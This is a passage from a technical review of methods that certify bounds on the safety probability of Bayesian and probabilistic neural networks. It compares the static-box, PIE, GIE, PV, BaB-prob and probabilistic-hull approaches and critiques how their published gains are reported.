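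A very narrow posterior can also cause the verifier to test a single point instead of a box. Neighbouring single-precision numbers near 0.1 are about 7 × 10⁻⁹ apart. If a weight near 0.1 has a standard deviation of 0.00001, a half-width of three times the variance is only 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, so both ends of the interval round to the same number.

Rounding can also make the computed mass too large. With 1,000 weights, a box that extends 7.1 standard deviations each way in every weight has a mass of about 1 − 10⁻⁹. In single precision, each weight's factor rounds to 1, so the program reports a bound of exactly 1. This bound is false if the network has any unsafe region of positive volume, because a normal posterior gives every such region positive probability. Double precision avoids the problem at this width.

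### Sampled masses and approximate posteriors

Where the product formula for a box's mass doesn't apply, a user can estimate the mass with random draws from the posterior. Counting the draws that land in the verified boxes and applying the exact binomial method gives a statistical lower bound. The draws must be new, because those used to build the boxes lie inside them by construction, and counting them would give every accepted box a substantial mass, however small it really was.

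With Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the masses are exact only for the finite collection of sampled weight vectors. If all 500 vectors in a collection pass, P_safe is 1 for that collection. For the distribution the vectors came from, the same result would support only a statistical lower bound of 0.994 at 95% confidence, and that bound requires independent draws, which successive draws generally aren't.

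A lower bound certified for an approximate posterior can be converted into one for the exact posterior if we know the most the two can differ in the probability they give to any set. If that maximum is 0.05, a bound of 0.90 becomes 0.85. Practitioners rarely know this maximum for a neural network.

Two methods are comparable only if they are run on the same trained posterior, because training can change a bound a lot. On digit networks with one hidden layer of 100 nodes, Wicker and colleagues could certify only low values of P_safe after standard training, even for input changes of 0.001. After training designed for robustness, they obtained useful bounds for changes of 0.1. They also found smaller bounds for one training method than for two others, and suggest this was because its posterior was wider. A higher bound on a different posterior may therefore reflect better training or less randomness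 in the weights.

### A checklist

Before subtracting one reported bound from another, check the following:

1. Does each number refer to single inputs, to all of *T* at once, or to the averaged prediction?
2. Are the trained posterior, any truncation and any rule for combining posteriors the same?
3. Do the input changes, rival classes, required margin and test images match?
4. Is each number a certified bound, a statistical bound or a sampled estimate?
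5. For static boxes, is the bound below *N* · (p_λ)^*k*?
6. Does the program give 0.233, not 0.466, for the two opposite boxes with two weights?
7. Does the verifier round outward, or require a margin larger than its possible rounding error?

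## Head-to-head experiments on Bayesian networks

Batten and colleagues compared static boxes, PIE and GIE on nine networks under the same computational budget. No theorem predicts how the three methods will compare under this condition. All three used the same posteriors, specifications and verifier (LBP), so their bounds can be compared directly.

### The networks and the budget

Eight of the networks classify MNIST digits. The one named 2x512, for example, has two hidden layers of 512 nodes each. Six come from the 2020 experiments of Wicker and colleagues and have very narrow posteriors, with standard deviations of about 0.00001. Batten and colleagues trained the other two, 2x50 and 2x150, whose posteriors have standard deviations of about 0.001.

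The ninth network classifies small colour photographs from the CIFAR10 dataset. It is a convolutional neural network (CNN), which applies the same small filters across the whole image. Its five convolutional layers have fixed weights, and only the three fully connected layers after them have a posterior.

Each method had the same limit on verifier calls per image, which Batten and colleagues don't report. GIE also had to compute gradients, but this added little to its running time. For the static boxes, the researchers corrected the error in the 2020 code and chose the width by grid search.

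The dominance theorem doesn't apply when the methods get the same number of calls, because they no longer use the same draws. With 60 calls, for example, the static method tests boxes around 60 draws, while PIE reaches only five draws if it needs 12 calls for each.

In a large network, using fewer draws and wider boxes usually gives a tighter bound, because even 60 narrow boxes have almost no probability mass. A very low limit on calls could reverse this result, because PIE would run out of calls while its first box was still narrow, whereas a well-chosen static box can succeed on the first call.

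### The results

The "Static", "PIE" and "GIE" columns give the mean certified lower bound on P_safe, in percent. "Radius" is the largest change the specification allows to each pixel.

| Network | Static | PIE | GIE | Radius | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1x128 | 26.0 | 56.9 | 58.4 | 0.025 | 96 | 40 |
| 1x256 | 22.0 | 50.0 | 51.2 | 0.025 | 94 | 42 |
| 1x512 | 10.0 | 35.0 | 37.3 | 0.025 | 94 | 36 |
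| 2x256 | 72.0 | 74.0 | 74.0 | 0.001 | 92 | 16 |
| 2x512 | 22.0 | 22.0 | 26.1 | 0.001 | 82 | 2 |
| 2x1024 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.001 | 68 | 0 |
| 2x50 | 58.6 | 67.3 | 71.8 | 0.01 | 96 | 70 |
| 2x150 | 49.8 | 54.9 | 56.4 | 0.001 | 92 | 54 |
| CIFAR10 CNN | 22.0 | 27.1 | 35.6 | 0 | 72 | 2 |

GIE has a higher mean than the static boxes on eight networks, and PIE does on seven. Batten and colleagues describe a significant improvement in all cases, but no method certified anything measurable on 2x1024, which has about 1.9 million weights, so the results on that network can't show which method is tighter.

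Most of the gain over static boxes comes from enlarging the boxes, and little comes from the gradient. The average bound over the nine networks is 31.4% for static boxes, 43.0% for PIE and 45.6% for GIE. The CNN is the clearest exception, because the gradient accounts for 8.5 points of its 13.6-point gain.

Comparing rows with each other can be misleading because the sizes of the pixel changes can differ. The 58.4% for 1x128 covers pixel changes 25 times as large as those covered by the 74.0% for 2x256.

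### Three ways to report a gain

According to the abstract, the new bounds are "up to 40% tighter". The paper doesn't define this percentage, and there are at least three ways to measure a rise from an old bound L_old to a new bound L_new:

- the gain in percentage points, L_new − L_old
- the ratio, L_new / L_old
- the share of the remaining gap closed, (L_new − L_old) / (1 − L_old)

The third formula uses 1 in place of the unknown P_safe, so it understates the share of the gap closed if P_safe is below 1. For the CNN, the formula gives 17%. If the true mean were 72%, equal to the network's accuracy, GIE would have closed 27% of the gap.

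The following table applies the three measures to the rise from static boxes to GIE.

| Network | Points | Ratio | Share of remaining gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1x128 | 32.4 | 2.25 | 44% |
| 1x256 | 29.2 | 2.33 | 37% |
| 1x512 | 27.3 | 3.73 | 30% |
| CIFAR10 CNN | 13.6 | 1.62 | 17% |
| 2x50 | 13.2 | 1.23 | 32% |
| 2x150 | 6.6 | 1.13 | 13% |
| 2x512 | 4.1 | 1.19 | 5% |
| 2x256 | 2.0 | 1.03 | 7% |
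| 2x1024 | 0.0 | undefined | 0% |

Among the networks with one hidden layer, 1x128 gained the most points and 1x512 the fewest, but 1x512 ranks above 1x128 by ratio. The 2x50 network ranks above 1x512 by share of the gap closed, although it gained less than half as many points.

None of the three measures has a maximum of 40%. The largest gain is 32.4 points, the largest ratio corresponds to a bound 273% higher, and the largest share of the gap closed is 44%, which is the nearest to 40%. The paper's conclusion also describes some bounds as 50% higher than a previous bound of just over 20%. This probably refers to 1x256, where PIE raised the bound from 22.0% to 50.0%. That increase is 28 points, or 127% in relative terms, so the 50% matches the new bound rather than the increase.

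Relative gains are hard to interpret without the starting value. *BNN-DP* (Adams and colleagues, 2023) reports an average improvement of 93% in certified lower bound over the method of Berrada and colleagues, on images of clothing. That could be a rise from 0.50 to 0.965 or from 0.001 to 0.00193. The bound is also on the averaged prediction, not on P_safe. Average gains also depend on whether the bounds are averaged before or after the gain is calculated. For the nine networks above, the mean bound rises by 45% from static boxes to GIE, but the mean of the individual gains is 81%, excluding 2x1024, which has no defined relative gain because its static bound is zero.

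Most comparisons need only the two bounds and their difference in percentage points, because that difference equals the reduction in the gap. When the bounds are near 1, the share of the gap closed is more useful. For example, raising a bound from 0.99 to 0.999 gains only 0.9 percentage points but cuts the largest possible failure probability by a factor of ten.

### What the means hide

On 1x256, hardly any images have a bound near 50%, so a mean bound of 50% would not describe a typical image. Batten and colleagues found that without gradient scaling, 89.1% of the correctly classified images had a bound above 99.9% or below 0.1%.

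This split is due to the number of weights. The 1x256 network has about 204,000 weights, and the author estimates that a box around a typical draw has a mass of about 1% if it extends six standard deviations each way, 86% at seven and 99.7% at eight. The bound is therefore near 1 for an image where the verifier accepts eight standard deviations and near 0 for one where it stops at five, and few images fall between.

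Batten and colleagues explain the low bounds slightly differently, saying that adversarial examples appear before the box has much mass. But LBP doesn't find adversarial examples. When it fails to prove that a box is safe, the box may still be safe.

The mean bound is the wrong summary for a user who needs P_safe to be at least 0.95. Suppose one method gives a bound of 0.5 on every image, and another gives 1 on half the images and 0 on the rest. Both have a mean of 0.5, but only the second method confirms that any images meet the requirement. Reporting the share of images whose bound reaches each of a few fixed levels would avoid this problem.

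Batten and colleagues averaged over 50 MNIST images in their study of gradient scaling. Every accuracy in the main table is a multiple of 2%, which is consistent with 50 images there too. If so, one image that moves from 0 to 1 changes the mean by two points. The static method trails GIE by 32.4 points on 1x128, so GIE must do better on at least 17 images, and the gap is unlikely to be due to the choice of images. The two-point gain on 2x256 could come from a single image.

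### How well tuned were the static boxes?

The per-image figures give some reason to doubt the baseline. About a tenth of the images have intermediate bounds on 1x256, so they can contribute at most about 10 points to PIE's mean of 50.0%. If misclassified images have bounds near 0, at least 40% of the images must have PIE bounds above 99.9%.

By the same estimate as before, a box around a typical draw must extend about 8.3 standard deviations each way to have a mass of 99.9%. A static method using this single width should therefore certify nearly all of those images, provided LBP accepts smaller boxes inside the ones it accepted for PIE. Its mean would then be close to 40%, compared with 22.0% from the grid search.

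Perhaps the grid was too coarse and skipped from a width with almost no mass to one that few images could pass. The static means fit this explanation, because seven of the nine are exact multiples of 2%, as they would be if each image received either nearly 100% or nearly 0. A finer grid might cut PIE's advantage on 1x256 from 28 points to about 10. This is an inference from published averages, and rerunning the released code with more widths would show whether it is right. PIE would keep a practical advantage either way, because it finds a width for each image without a separate search.

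### The study of gradient scaling

Batten and colleagues varied GIE's gradient scaling factor, ρ, from about −0.2 to 0.6 on six of the networks and plotted the mean bound. With ρ at 0, GIE is the same as PIE. The best ρ was above 0 on all six networks, but its value and the size of the effect differed between them.

This is weaker evidence for GIE than it may appear, because if a range of settings includes 0, the best setting can't do worse than 0 on the images used to choose it. A fairer test would choose ρ on one set of images and report the bounds on another. If the main table uses the best ρ for each network, GIE's lead of one or two points on the networks with one hidden layer may partly reflect this choice. The bounds are valid however ρ was chosen.

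The effect on a single image can be much larger. For one CIFAR10 photograph, the bound was 36.5% with ρ at 0 and 97.8% with ρ at 0.2. Batten and colleagues chose this image as an illustration, so it isn't typical. Averaging makes such a change look small, since a rise of 61.3 points on one image out of 50 adds only 1.2 points to the mean. The CNN also had more room for such gains, because only 68.6% of its correctly classified images had bounds above 99.9% or below 0.1%.

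### Attacks at one radius, certificates at another

Every network in the table has the mismatch noted for 2x256. The attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.05, but the certificates cover at most half that radius, so the attack results can't confirm or contradict the bounds. Running the attacks at the certified radius, on networks drawn from the posterior, would have given a rough upper limit for each bound.

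The radius of 0 for CIFAR10 means that *T* contains only the original photograph, so the bound accounts for random weights but not for altered images. If sampled networks have roughly the 72% accuracy shown in the table, the true mean of P_safe is probably at least 72%, and GIE certifies about half of that.

### What the experiment leaves untested

All the runs used LBP. IBP would reject more boxes and a more precise verifier would reject fewer, so either could change the size of PIE's advantage. The posteriors were all Gaussian with independent weights. The table isn't enough to isolate the effect of posterior width, because the two MNIST networks with wider posteriors also differ from the others in size and from each other in radius. It also doesn't show how much the means would vary with a new set of random draws. The only evidence for networks larger than 2x512, which has roughly 670,000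 weights, is the row of zeros for 2x1024.

The experiments also omit a simple competitor, a box centred on the posterior mean. For 1x256, this box must extend about 5.9 standard deviations from its centre to contain 99.9% of the posterior mass, compared with 8.3 for a box around a typical draw (author's estimate). The verifier is more likely to accept narrower boxes, so expanding a single box from the mean might beat PIE and GIE with far fewer verifier calls.

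### Later experiments

As of October 2026, there appears to be no later comparison on these nine networks. Mohammadi and colleagues cite PIE and GIE in their 2026 paper on federated learning but don't run them. For each of five fixed widths, from three to seven standard deviations, they place boxes around 200 draws and verify them with IBP. One of their networks is also called 1x128, but they trained it themselves on a subset of MNIST and certified it for changes of 0.001 per pixel, a twenty-fifth of the radius used for the 2024 network of the same name. Their higher bounds are therefore not evidence that their method is tighter than PIE.

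Their results suggest where expansion would help. In one group of runs with 1x128 on MNIST, IBP accepted every sampled weight vector on every image, yet the mean certified bound was 92.74%, with no variation between runs. The author estimates that in a network of this size, a box extending seven standard deviations around a typical draw has a mass of about 93%. For 1x64, the estimate is 96% and the published bound is 95.73%. In both cases, the largest width on the list seems to have limited the bound, rather than the verifier. PIE would have gone on to test wider boxes. If a box extending eight standard deviations had passed, the bound for 1x128 would have risen to about 99.8%.

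## Bounds from both sides

A lower bound by itself limits the gap only to 1 minus the bound. A certified upper bound, which is a number proved to be no smaller than the safety probability, can make this limit much smaller. If L is the lower bound and U the upper bound, then

P_safe − L ≤ U − L

The right side is the width of the interval from L to U, and it bounds the unknown gap without sampling or any chance of error. For example, if the lower bound is 0.70 and the upper bound is 0.75, the gap is at most 0.05.

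An upper bound can also prove that a network fails a requirement, which a low lower bound can't do. If P_safe must be at least 0.9 and U is 0.6, the network fails. If two methods give intervals for the same probability, a user can keep the higher lower bound and the lower upper bound. If the intervals don't overlap, at least one is wrong.

### Certifying unsafe weights

Every weight vector outside the safe weight set is unsafe, so P_safe is 1 minus the mass of the unsafe vectors. In their 2023 paper, Wicker and colleagues look for disjoint boxes K_1, K_2 and so on that contain only unsafe weight vectors. Then

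P_safe ≤ 1 − Σ_i P(K_i)

The upper bound uses boxes built the same way as those for the lower bound, but a different test. A box counts as unsafe if its whole output range lies outside the safe set *S*. If the range lies partly inside *S*, the box counts toward neither bound.

This test is stricter than it needs to be. A weight vector is unsafe if it fails on a single input in *T*, but when the verifier propagates all of *T* at once, it certifies the box as unsafe only if every input fails. In the earlier example, ten equally likely weight vectors each misclassify a different one of ten images. P_safe is 0, but no vector fails on all ten images, so the test certifies none of them as unsafe and the upper bound stays at 1.

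The upper bound requires only one input for each box and a proof that every weight vector in the box fails on it. In the example, testing each vector on its own bad image lowers the upper bound to 0. An attack is a natural way to find such an input, and Wicker and colleagues note that attacks can improve their upper bounds. If the attack misses a failing input, the bound is looser but still valid, because a box counts as failing only if the verifier proves that all of it fails.

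### The two-weight network from above

The two-weight network has a lower bound of 0.919 from five safe regions, and its true P_safe is about 0.948. Its output is w₁w₂ when both weights are positive, and it is unsafe above 1. A box in this quarter of the plane is therefore unsafe if the product at its lower left corner is at least 1. (A corner where the product is exactly 1 is safe, but a single point has no mass.)

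| Unsafe region | Smallest output | Mass | Upper bound so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ and w₂ both above 1 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0.1587 × 0.1587 = 0.0252 | 0.975 |
| w₁ above 2, w₂ from 0.5 to 1 | 2 × 0.5 = 1 | 0.0228 × 0.1499 = 0.0034 | 0.971 |
| w₁ from 0.5 to 1, w₂ above 2 | 0.5 × 2 = 1 | 0.1499 × 0.0228 = 0.0034 | 0.968 |

P_safe therefore lies between 0.919 and 0.968. The upper bound lowers the maximum possible gap between P_safe and its lower bound from 0.081 to 0.049. The true gap is about 0.029.

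The width of 0.049 is also the probability mass of the weights that no certified box covers. These weights lie in a strip around the curve w₁w₂ = 1, and certifying more boxes on either side of the curve makes the strip thinner.

### Published intervals for Bayesian networks

In the collision-avoidance study described earlier, Wicker and colleagues also computed upper bounds. They called a region of encounters unsafe if its upper bound was below 0.05, and reported that 21% of the regions were unsafe. About 6% met neither this threshold nor the one for safety.

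The unsafe results have the same problem as the safe ones. An upper bound below 0.05 requires unsafe boxes with a total mass above 0.95, far more than five boxes of the stated width can have.

The same paper uses the two bounds to bracket the size of input change at which P_safe falls to 0.7. For networks that predict the strength of concrete, the lower bound typically stayed above 0.7 for changes up to about 0.03, and the upper bound fell below 0.7 at about 0.06. Reporting the interval this way helps engineers see which changes the network tolerates. But the stated settings don't support these figures either, because ten boxes that extend two standard deviations each way, in a network with about 1,000 weights, have a total mass below 10⁻¹⁹ (author's calculation).

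Wicker and colleagues also measured interval widths for the averaged prediction. For networks trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the mean width was 0.11 and the largest was 0.72. Part of this width may reflect real variation in the averaged probability over *T*, since even perfect bounds would be as far apart as its values at the worst and best inputs. For networks trained with variational inference, the mean width was 0.08, which is again hard to reconcile with the stated settings. Five boxes with those settings would leave almost all of the posterior mass outside, and any mass outside the boxes adds its full amount to the width.

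### Branch and bound

Certified intervals have worked better for networks with fixed weights and random inputs. Here a method can divide up the input space instead of the weight space, and a region is unsafe only if every input in it gives an unsafe output. The usual procedure is branch and bound:

1. Start with one box that contains all or nearly all of the input probability, and mark it undecided.
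2. Choose an undecided box and bound the network's outputs over it.
3. If all the outputs are safe, add the box's probability to the safe total. If all are unsafe, add it to the unsafe total. Otherwise, split the box and mark the parts undecided.
4. Set L to the safe total and U to 1 minus the unsafe total.
5. Stop if the interval is narrow enough or settles the question. Otherwise, return to step 2.

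For example, suppose a network has one standard normal input *x*, its output is 1 − ReLU(*x*), and positive outputs are safe. The network is safe when *x* is below 1, so its safety probability is 0.841. The table shows what happens when branch and bound starts with the range from −3 to 3 and halves the undecided part at each step (author's calculation).

| Cut at | Newly settled | L | U | Width |
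|---|---|---|---|---|
| no cut | nothing | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | −3 to 0 is safe | 0.499 | 1 | 0.501 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 to 3 is unsafe | 0.499 | 0.935 | 0.436 |
| 0.75 | 0 to 0.75 is safe | 0.772 | 0.935 | 0.163 |
| 1.125 | 1.125 to 1.5 is unsafe | 0.772 | 0.871 | 0.099 |

The inputs between 0.75 and 1.125 are still undecided. Inputs below −3 or above 3 have a total probability of 0.003, and counting them as undecided too keeps the interval valid for the whole normal distribution.

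A narrow interval isn't always needed. If the requirement is a safety probability of at least 0.7, the third cut settles it, even though the interval is still 0.163 wide. But an interval from 0.945 to 0.955 can't settle a requirement of 0.95, although it is only 0.01 wide. The time taken to settle a requirement therefore isn't comparable with the time taken to reach a given width.

### Splitting the inputs

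*Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2025) describes PV, an algorithm that splits boxes of inputs, bounds the outputs with linear functions, and processes many boxes in parallel on a graphics processor.

PV can also check statements that combine several probabilities. Suppose a hiring network accepts disadvantaged applicants with a probability between 0.40 and 0.42, and advantaged applicants with a probability between 0.48 and 0.50. The ratio is then at least 0.40/0.50, or 0.80, which passes the fairness test from the first section. If the intervals are too wide to decide, PV refines them and checks the statement again.

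Boetius and colleagues prove that PV is sound, and that it is complete under what they call mildly restrictive conditions, with suitable rules for choosing and splitting boxes. Input splitting can't be complete without some conditions. For instance, if the safety probability is exactly 0.95 and the requirement is at least 0.95, the lower bound may rise toward 0.95 forever without reaching it.

Boetius and colleagues mainly compare solving times in their experiments. One test uses ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks for aircraft collision avoidance with five inputs each. PV's mean solving time in a robustness study of these networks was 21 seconds, compared with 33 minutes for SpaceScanner, an earlier sound method that divides the inputs into polytopes. PV also took less than a minute on fairness problems that another sound method, FairSquare, couldn't solve in 15 minutes. Like PV, FairSquare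 divides the inputs into boxes, but it refines them with a logical solver, which is much slower than bound propagation.

### Why input splitting struggles with many inputs

The undecided boxes lie along the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs. With one input variable, this boundary is a few points, and each cut roughly halves the undecided range around a point. With more variables, the boundary is a surface that many boxes touch.

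Suppose *d* inputs are uniformly distributed over a cube with sides of length 1, and a slanted boundary runs through it. If we divide the cube into small cubes of side *h*, roughly 1/h^(*d*−1) of them touch the boundary and remain undecided. Their total volume, about *h*, is the width of the interval, so halving that width multiplies the number of undecided cubes by about 2^(*d*−1). This factor is 16 for five inputs, 256 for nine, and more than 10²³⁵ for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image (author's calculation).

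This estimate assumes boxes of equal size and a boundary that depends on every input. A good method uses large boxes away from the boundary and doesn't cut along inputs that hardly affect the output. The number of inputs is therefore an imperfect guide to difficulty, but with hundreds of relevant inputs, no choice of cuts is likely to help enough.

### Splitting the neurons

BaB-prob, the method of Wang and Tsiotras, splits on neurons instead. It picks a ReLU whose input could be negative or positive and treats the two signs as separate cases. In each case the ReLU is linear, so bound propagation no longer has to approximate it.

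For the network 1 − ReLU(*x*), a single split at zero makes the lower bound nearly exact. Before the split, the line ½*x* + 1½ bounds the ReLU from above between −3 and 3, so the output is at least −½ − ½*x*. This proves safety only for *x* below −1 and gives a lower bound of 0.16. After the split, the output is 1 when *x* is negative and 1 − *x* otherwise. These cases contribute 0.50 and 0.34, so the lower bound rises to 0.84, which is the true value apart from the small probability outside the range. Halving the input range four times left a width of 0.099.

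For larger networks, BaB-prob keeps a list of cases, each with lower and upper bounds on the probability that the case occurs and the output is safe. Adding these bounds over all the cases gives L and U. BaB-prob always splits the case whose two bounds are furthest apart.

Wang and Tsiotras tested two rules for choosing which neuron to split. The first works through the layers in order, so that the network before the chosen neuron contains no approximations. The second estimates how much each split would improve the output bound, and skips neurons if the linear bounds too often leave their sign unclear. The first rule worked better on fully connected networks, and the second on convolutional ones, where it sometimes needed a hundredth as many splits.

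The completeness proof is simple because a network has finitely many neurons. Once BaB-prob has split every neuron that could have either sign, no approximation remains and L equals U. The proof covers feedforward ReLU networks, and Wang and Tsiotras say it extends to other piecewise linear activations. It guarantees that the method eventually stops, though this can take a long time because *n* neurons can produce up to 2^*n* cases.

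The reported results are weaker than the theorem in two ways. First, the theorem assumes exact probabilities for each case, but calculating them is slow with many inputs, so Wang and Tsiotras estimated each one from 100,000 random samples, which makes their verdicts statistical. They report a confidence above 99.99% for more than 99.5% of the problems they solved. However, their formula treats the final check as the only one, while the program checks its estimates repeatedly and can stop when they look good enough. Second, they assume bounded inputs and use a region that contains 99.7% of the Gaussian noise. If the noise is cut off there and rescaled, a probability of 0.95 guarantees only about 0.947 for the full distribution.

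### What the BaB-prob experiments found

Wang and Tsiotras compared BaB-prob with PV and with PROVEN, a 2019 method that uses linear bounds without splitting. They required a safety probability of 0.95 and gave each method 120 seconds per problem. Most of the problems come from an annual competition for neural network verifiers. The table shows the share of problems each method settled, whether the answer was yes or no, with mean times in brackets. For BaB-prob, it uses whichever rule settled more problems.

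| Benchmark | Inputs | PROVEN | PV | BaB-prob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| linearizenn | 4 | 20% | 100% (0.1 s) | 95% (21 s) |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 10% | 92% (15 s) | 48% (64 s) |
| cersyve (control tasks) | 2–5 | 0% | 92% (20 s) | 100% (9 s) |
| safenlp | 30 | 35% | 42% (74 s) | 99.8% (1 s) |
| collins_rul | 400–800 | 92% | 94% (9 s) | 97% (5 s) |
| relusplitter (MNIST) | 784 | 19% | 19% (98 s) | 100% (2 s) |
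| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 49% | 7% (112 s) | 57% (57 s) |

PV did better on two of the three benchmarks with at most five inputs, and BaB-prob did better on everything else. The collins_rul results show that input splitting can work even when there are many inputs. PROVEN settled 92% of those problems without splitting, so most of them were probably easy.

BaB-prob itself slows down on the larger MNIST networks that Wang and Tsiotras trained. On the network with two hidden layers of 256 nodes each, it settled all 30 problems in an average of 0.25 seconds, while PV settled a third of them. On the network with ten hidden layers of 1,024 nodes each, BaB-prob settled 57% and PV 7%. The noise was also very small. If its 99.7% region is a Euclidean ball of radius 0.02, as the description suggests, each pixel's noise has a standard deviation of about 0.0007 (author's estimate).

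These experiments record only whether a method settled the requirement in time, so they don't show how wide the intervals were. A method that failed could have ended with an interval from 0.94 to 0.96 or one from 0 to 1.

### Cutting near the safety boundary

Li and colleagues return to splitting the inputs but choose the cuts more carefully. They align their boxes, which they call probabilistic hulls, with the axes of the Gaussian distribution, so the product formula for a box's probability holds even when the inputs are correlated.

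The algorithm picks the undecided box with the highest probability and runs the network on random inputs from it. If some outputs are safe and others unsafe, it draws more samples, favouring those with outputs close to the safety limit. It then fits a regression tree, a series of yes-or-no questions such as "is the first input below 0.3?", chosen so that inputs with the same answers have similar outputs. Each set of answers describes a smaller box, and CROWN then tests each of these boxes.

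The samples only decide where to cut, so an unlucky sample can't make the interval wrong. Li and colleagues prove that the interval can be narrowed to any chosen width. They adapt the proof from ordinary branch and bound, so it depends on the cuts eventually shrinking the undecided boxes in every direction. The method doesn't require ReLUs.

The experiments use a looser stopping rule than the theorem. In the theorem, the program stops when the total probability of the undecided boxes is below the tolerance. In the experiments, it stops when no single undecided box has a probability above the tolerance, so thousands of small boxes can still add up to a wide interval. On one ACAS Xu network, the limit for each box was 0.00001 but the final interval was 0.076 wide, so at least 7,600 boxes must have remained undecided.

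The table gives the lowest and highest results for each group of problems.

| Problems | Inputs | Hulls: width | Hulls: time | Baseline | Baseline: width | Baseline: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 ACAS Xu networks | 5 | 0.015–0.076 | 47–386 s | ProbStar | 0.046–0.120 | 145–747 s |
| 4 rocket-landing problems | 9 | 0.079–0.652 | 13–34 s | ProbStar | 0.357–0.832 | 117–225 s |
| 9 tanh networks | 5 | 0.014–0.078 | 60–1,339 s | basic branch and bound | 0.016–0.232 | 1,020–1,800 s |

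ProbStar, a 2023 method for ReLU networks, follows sets of inputs through the network and splits them wherever a ReLU changes from zero to positive. The basic branch and bound method always halves a box along its longest side. It reached its 1,800-second limit on seven of the nine tanh networks that Li and colleagues trained to imitate ACAS Xu networks.

The hull method gave narrower intervals than the baseline, ProbStar, on every problem, but the comparison wasn't entirely even. The hull method ran on a GPU, while ProbStar could only use CPUs, though the hull method was also faster on every ACAS Xu network when neither ran in parallel. Li and colleagues also tuned their settings on one ACAS Xu network and one rocket-landing problem that appear in the results.

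Interval widths don't show which method has the tighter bound on each side. On the ACAS Xu networks, the hull method had the higher lower bound in all nine cases, but ProbStar had the lower upper bound in eight and tied in the ninth. On network 1-6, the hull method gave an interval from 0.985 to 1.000 and ProbStar gave one from 0.934 to 0.997. If both are valid, the safety probability lies between 0.985 and 0.997, a narrower interval than either method found. A user who only needs to prove that a network is safe enough would still choose the hull method. For a requirement of 0.95, its lower bound proves that four of the nine networks meet it, while ProbStar's proves this for one.

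On one rocket-landing problem with nine inputs, the hulls left an interval 0.65 wide, which is too wide for most purposes. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method still suffers from the curse of dimensionality in the worst case.

### Where the rankings conflict

The papers' results for input splitting on ACAS Xu appear to conflict. Li and colleagues report that branch and bound did not finish within two hours on any of the nine networks, and they cite Boetius and colleagues for this baseline. But PV took 21 seconds on average in the original study, and Wang and Tsiotras found that it settled 92% of their ACAS Xu problems within two minutes.

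Differences in the programs and the tasks could explain this. Li and colleagues describe their baseline as a basic version that cuts the longest side, so it may lack PV's better rules for choosing and splitting boxes. Their baseline also had to continue until every undecided box was tiny, whereas PV in the other comparison could stop once it had settled whether the probability reached 0.95. So the timeouts don't show that hulls are faster than PV.

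The papers agree more on whether to split inputs or neurons. With five inputs, PV settled more ACAS Xu problems than BaB-prob, and the hulls gave narrower intervals than ProbStar, which, like BaB-prob, splits cases by the signs of neurons. With hundreds of inputs, splitting neurons usually works better. None of the three papers compares the hull method with BaB-prob or the original version of PV, so there is no evidence for a full ranking.

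### Why these methods don't transfer to random weights

The simplest obstacle is the number of random quantities. Boetius and colleagues point out that networks typically have vastly more parameters than inputs, and say that PV can be complete and still practical because it is restricted to fixed weights. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs but around 13,000 weights (author's calculation). If all of these weights were random, halving every side of a weight box just once would produce 2^13,000 boxes.

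Better cuts would not solve this. On ACAS Xu, Li and colleagues used regression trees with at most five splits on the path to each box, so each tree can shorten at most five sides of a given box. With five inputs, that could be every side, but with 13,000 random weights, at least 12,995 sides would keep their full width.

Splitting on neurons has a different problem. Fixing the sign of every neuron makes the output linear in the inputs but not in the weights, because the layers multiply weights together. In the two-weight network, fixing both signs as positive makes the output w₁w₂, so the safety boundary is still a curve. BaB-prob would then have no neurons left to split, but linear bounds would still be inexact, so its completeness proof doesn't apply.

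Even if a method splits the weight boxes down to single points, bound propagation can fail because of the range of inputs, as IBP did in the four-weight example. A complete method would therefore have to split the inputs in *T* as well as the weights. Wicker and colleagues mention branch and bound as a way to tighten their own intervals but expect it to increase computing time sharply.

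## What a tighter bound costs

Splitting boxes of weights takes too long in large networks, but a user who wants a higher certified bound on P_safe can instead use computation to test more boxes, enlarge each box, switch to a tighter verifier, or account more exactly for overlaps between boxes. Each option narrows a different part of the gap between the bound and P_safe, so the wrong choice can take a lot of time and hardly change the bound.

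### Boxes and verifiers

Testing more boxes tightens the bound when much of the gap comes from safe weights that no box covers. The computation required grows in proportion to the number of draws. In a large network, though, a narrow box has so little probability mass that adding thousands more barely raises the bound.

Enlarging the boxes also covers more safe weights, and each box can be sized to fit the space around its own draw. Each width tried requires one verifier call, and enlarging a box stops helping once the verifier rejects it.

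A tighter verifier accepts safe boxes that a looser one rejects, so using larger boxes often improves the bound only with a tighter verifier. Suppose that in a network with 1,000 weights, IBP accepts boxes up to three standard deviations each way and LBP accepts boxes up to 3.9, but one LBP call takes as long as five IBP calls. Each narrower box has a mass of at most 0.067, wherever it lies, so five of them can certify at most 0.335. In the same time, LBP can certify one box around the posterior mean, with a mass of about 0.9. Batten and colleagues also recommend tighter verifiers for large networks.

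According to Wicker and colleagues (2020), the computation for an IBP call grows as *Knm* and that for an LBP call as *K*²*nm*, where *K* is the number of hidden layers and the largest weight matrix has *n* rows and *m* columns. LBP therefore becomes slower relative to IBP as networks get deeper. The formulas leave out constant factors, which can matter just as much. With one hidden layer the formulas are equal, but LBP took five times as long as IBP in the aircraft test below.

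A verifier can also be faster and looser than standard IBP. In the later version of their 2023 paper, Wicker and colleagues mention a more efficient way to multiply intervals, with an over-approximation factor of 1.5. One method of this kind stores each interval as a midpoint and a half-width. To multiply two intervals from 0 to 2, it multiplies the midpoints to get 1 and computes a half-width of 3, which gives a range of −2 to 4. The exact range is 0 to 4, so the result is 1.5 times as wide as necessary. But the method needs only ordinary matrix products, which graphics processors compute very quickly.

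### The cost of counting overlaps

Exact accounting recovers mass that a shortcut leaves out of the sum, but it doesn't certify any new weights. In the earlier example of three overlapping intervals, stopping after the pairwise overlaps gave 0.31, although the union has a mass of 0.997. Adding back the triple overlap's mass of 0.683 makes up the difference.

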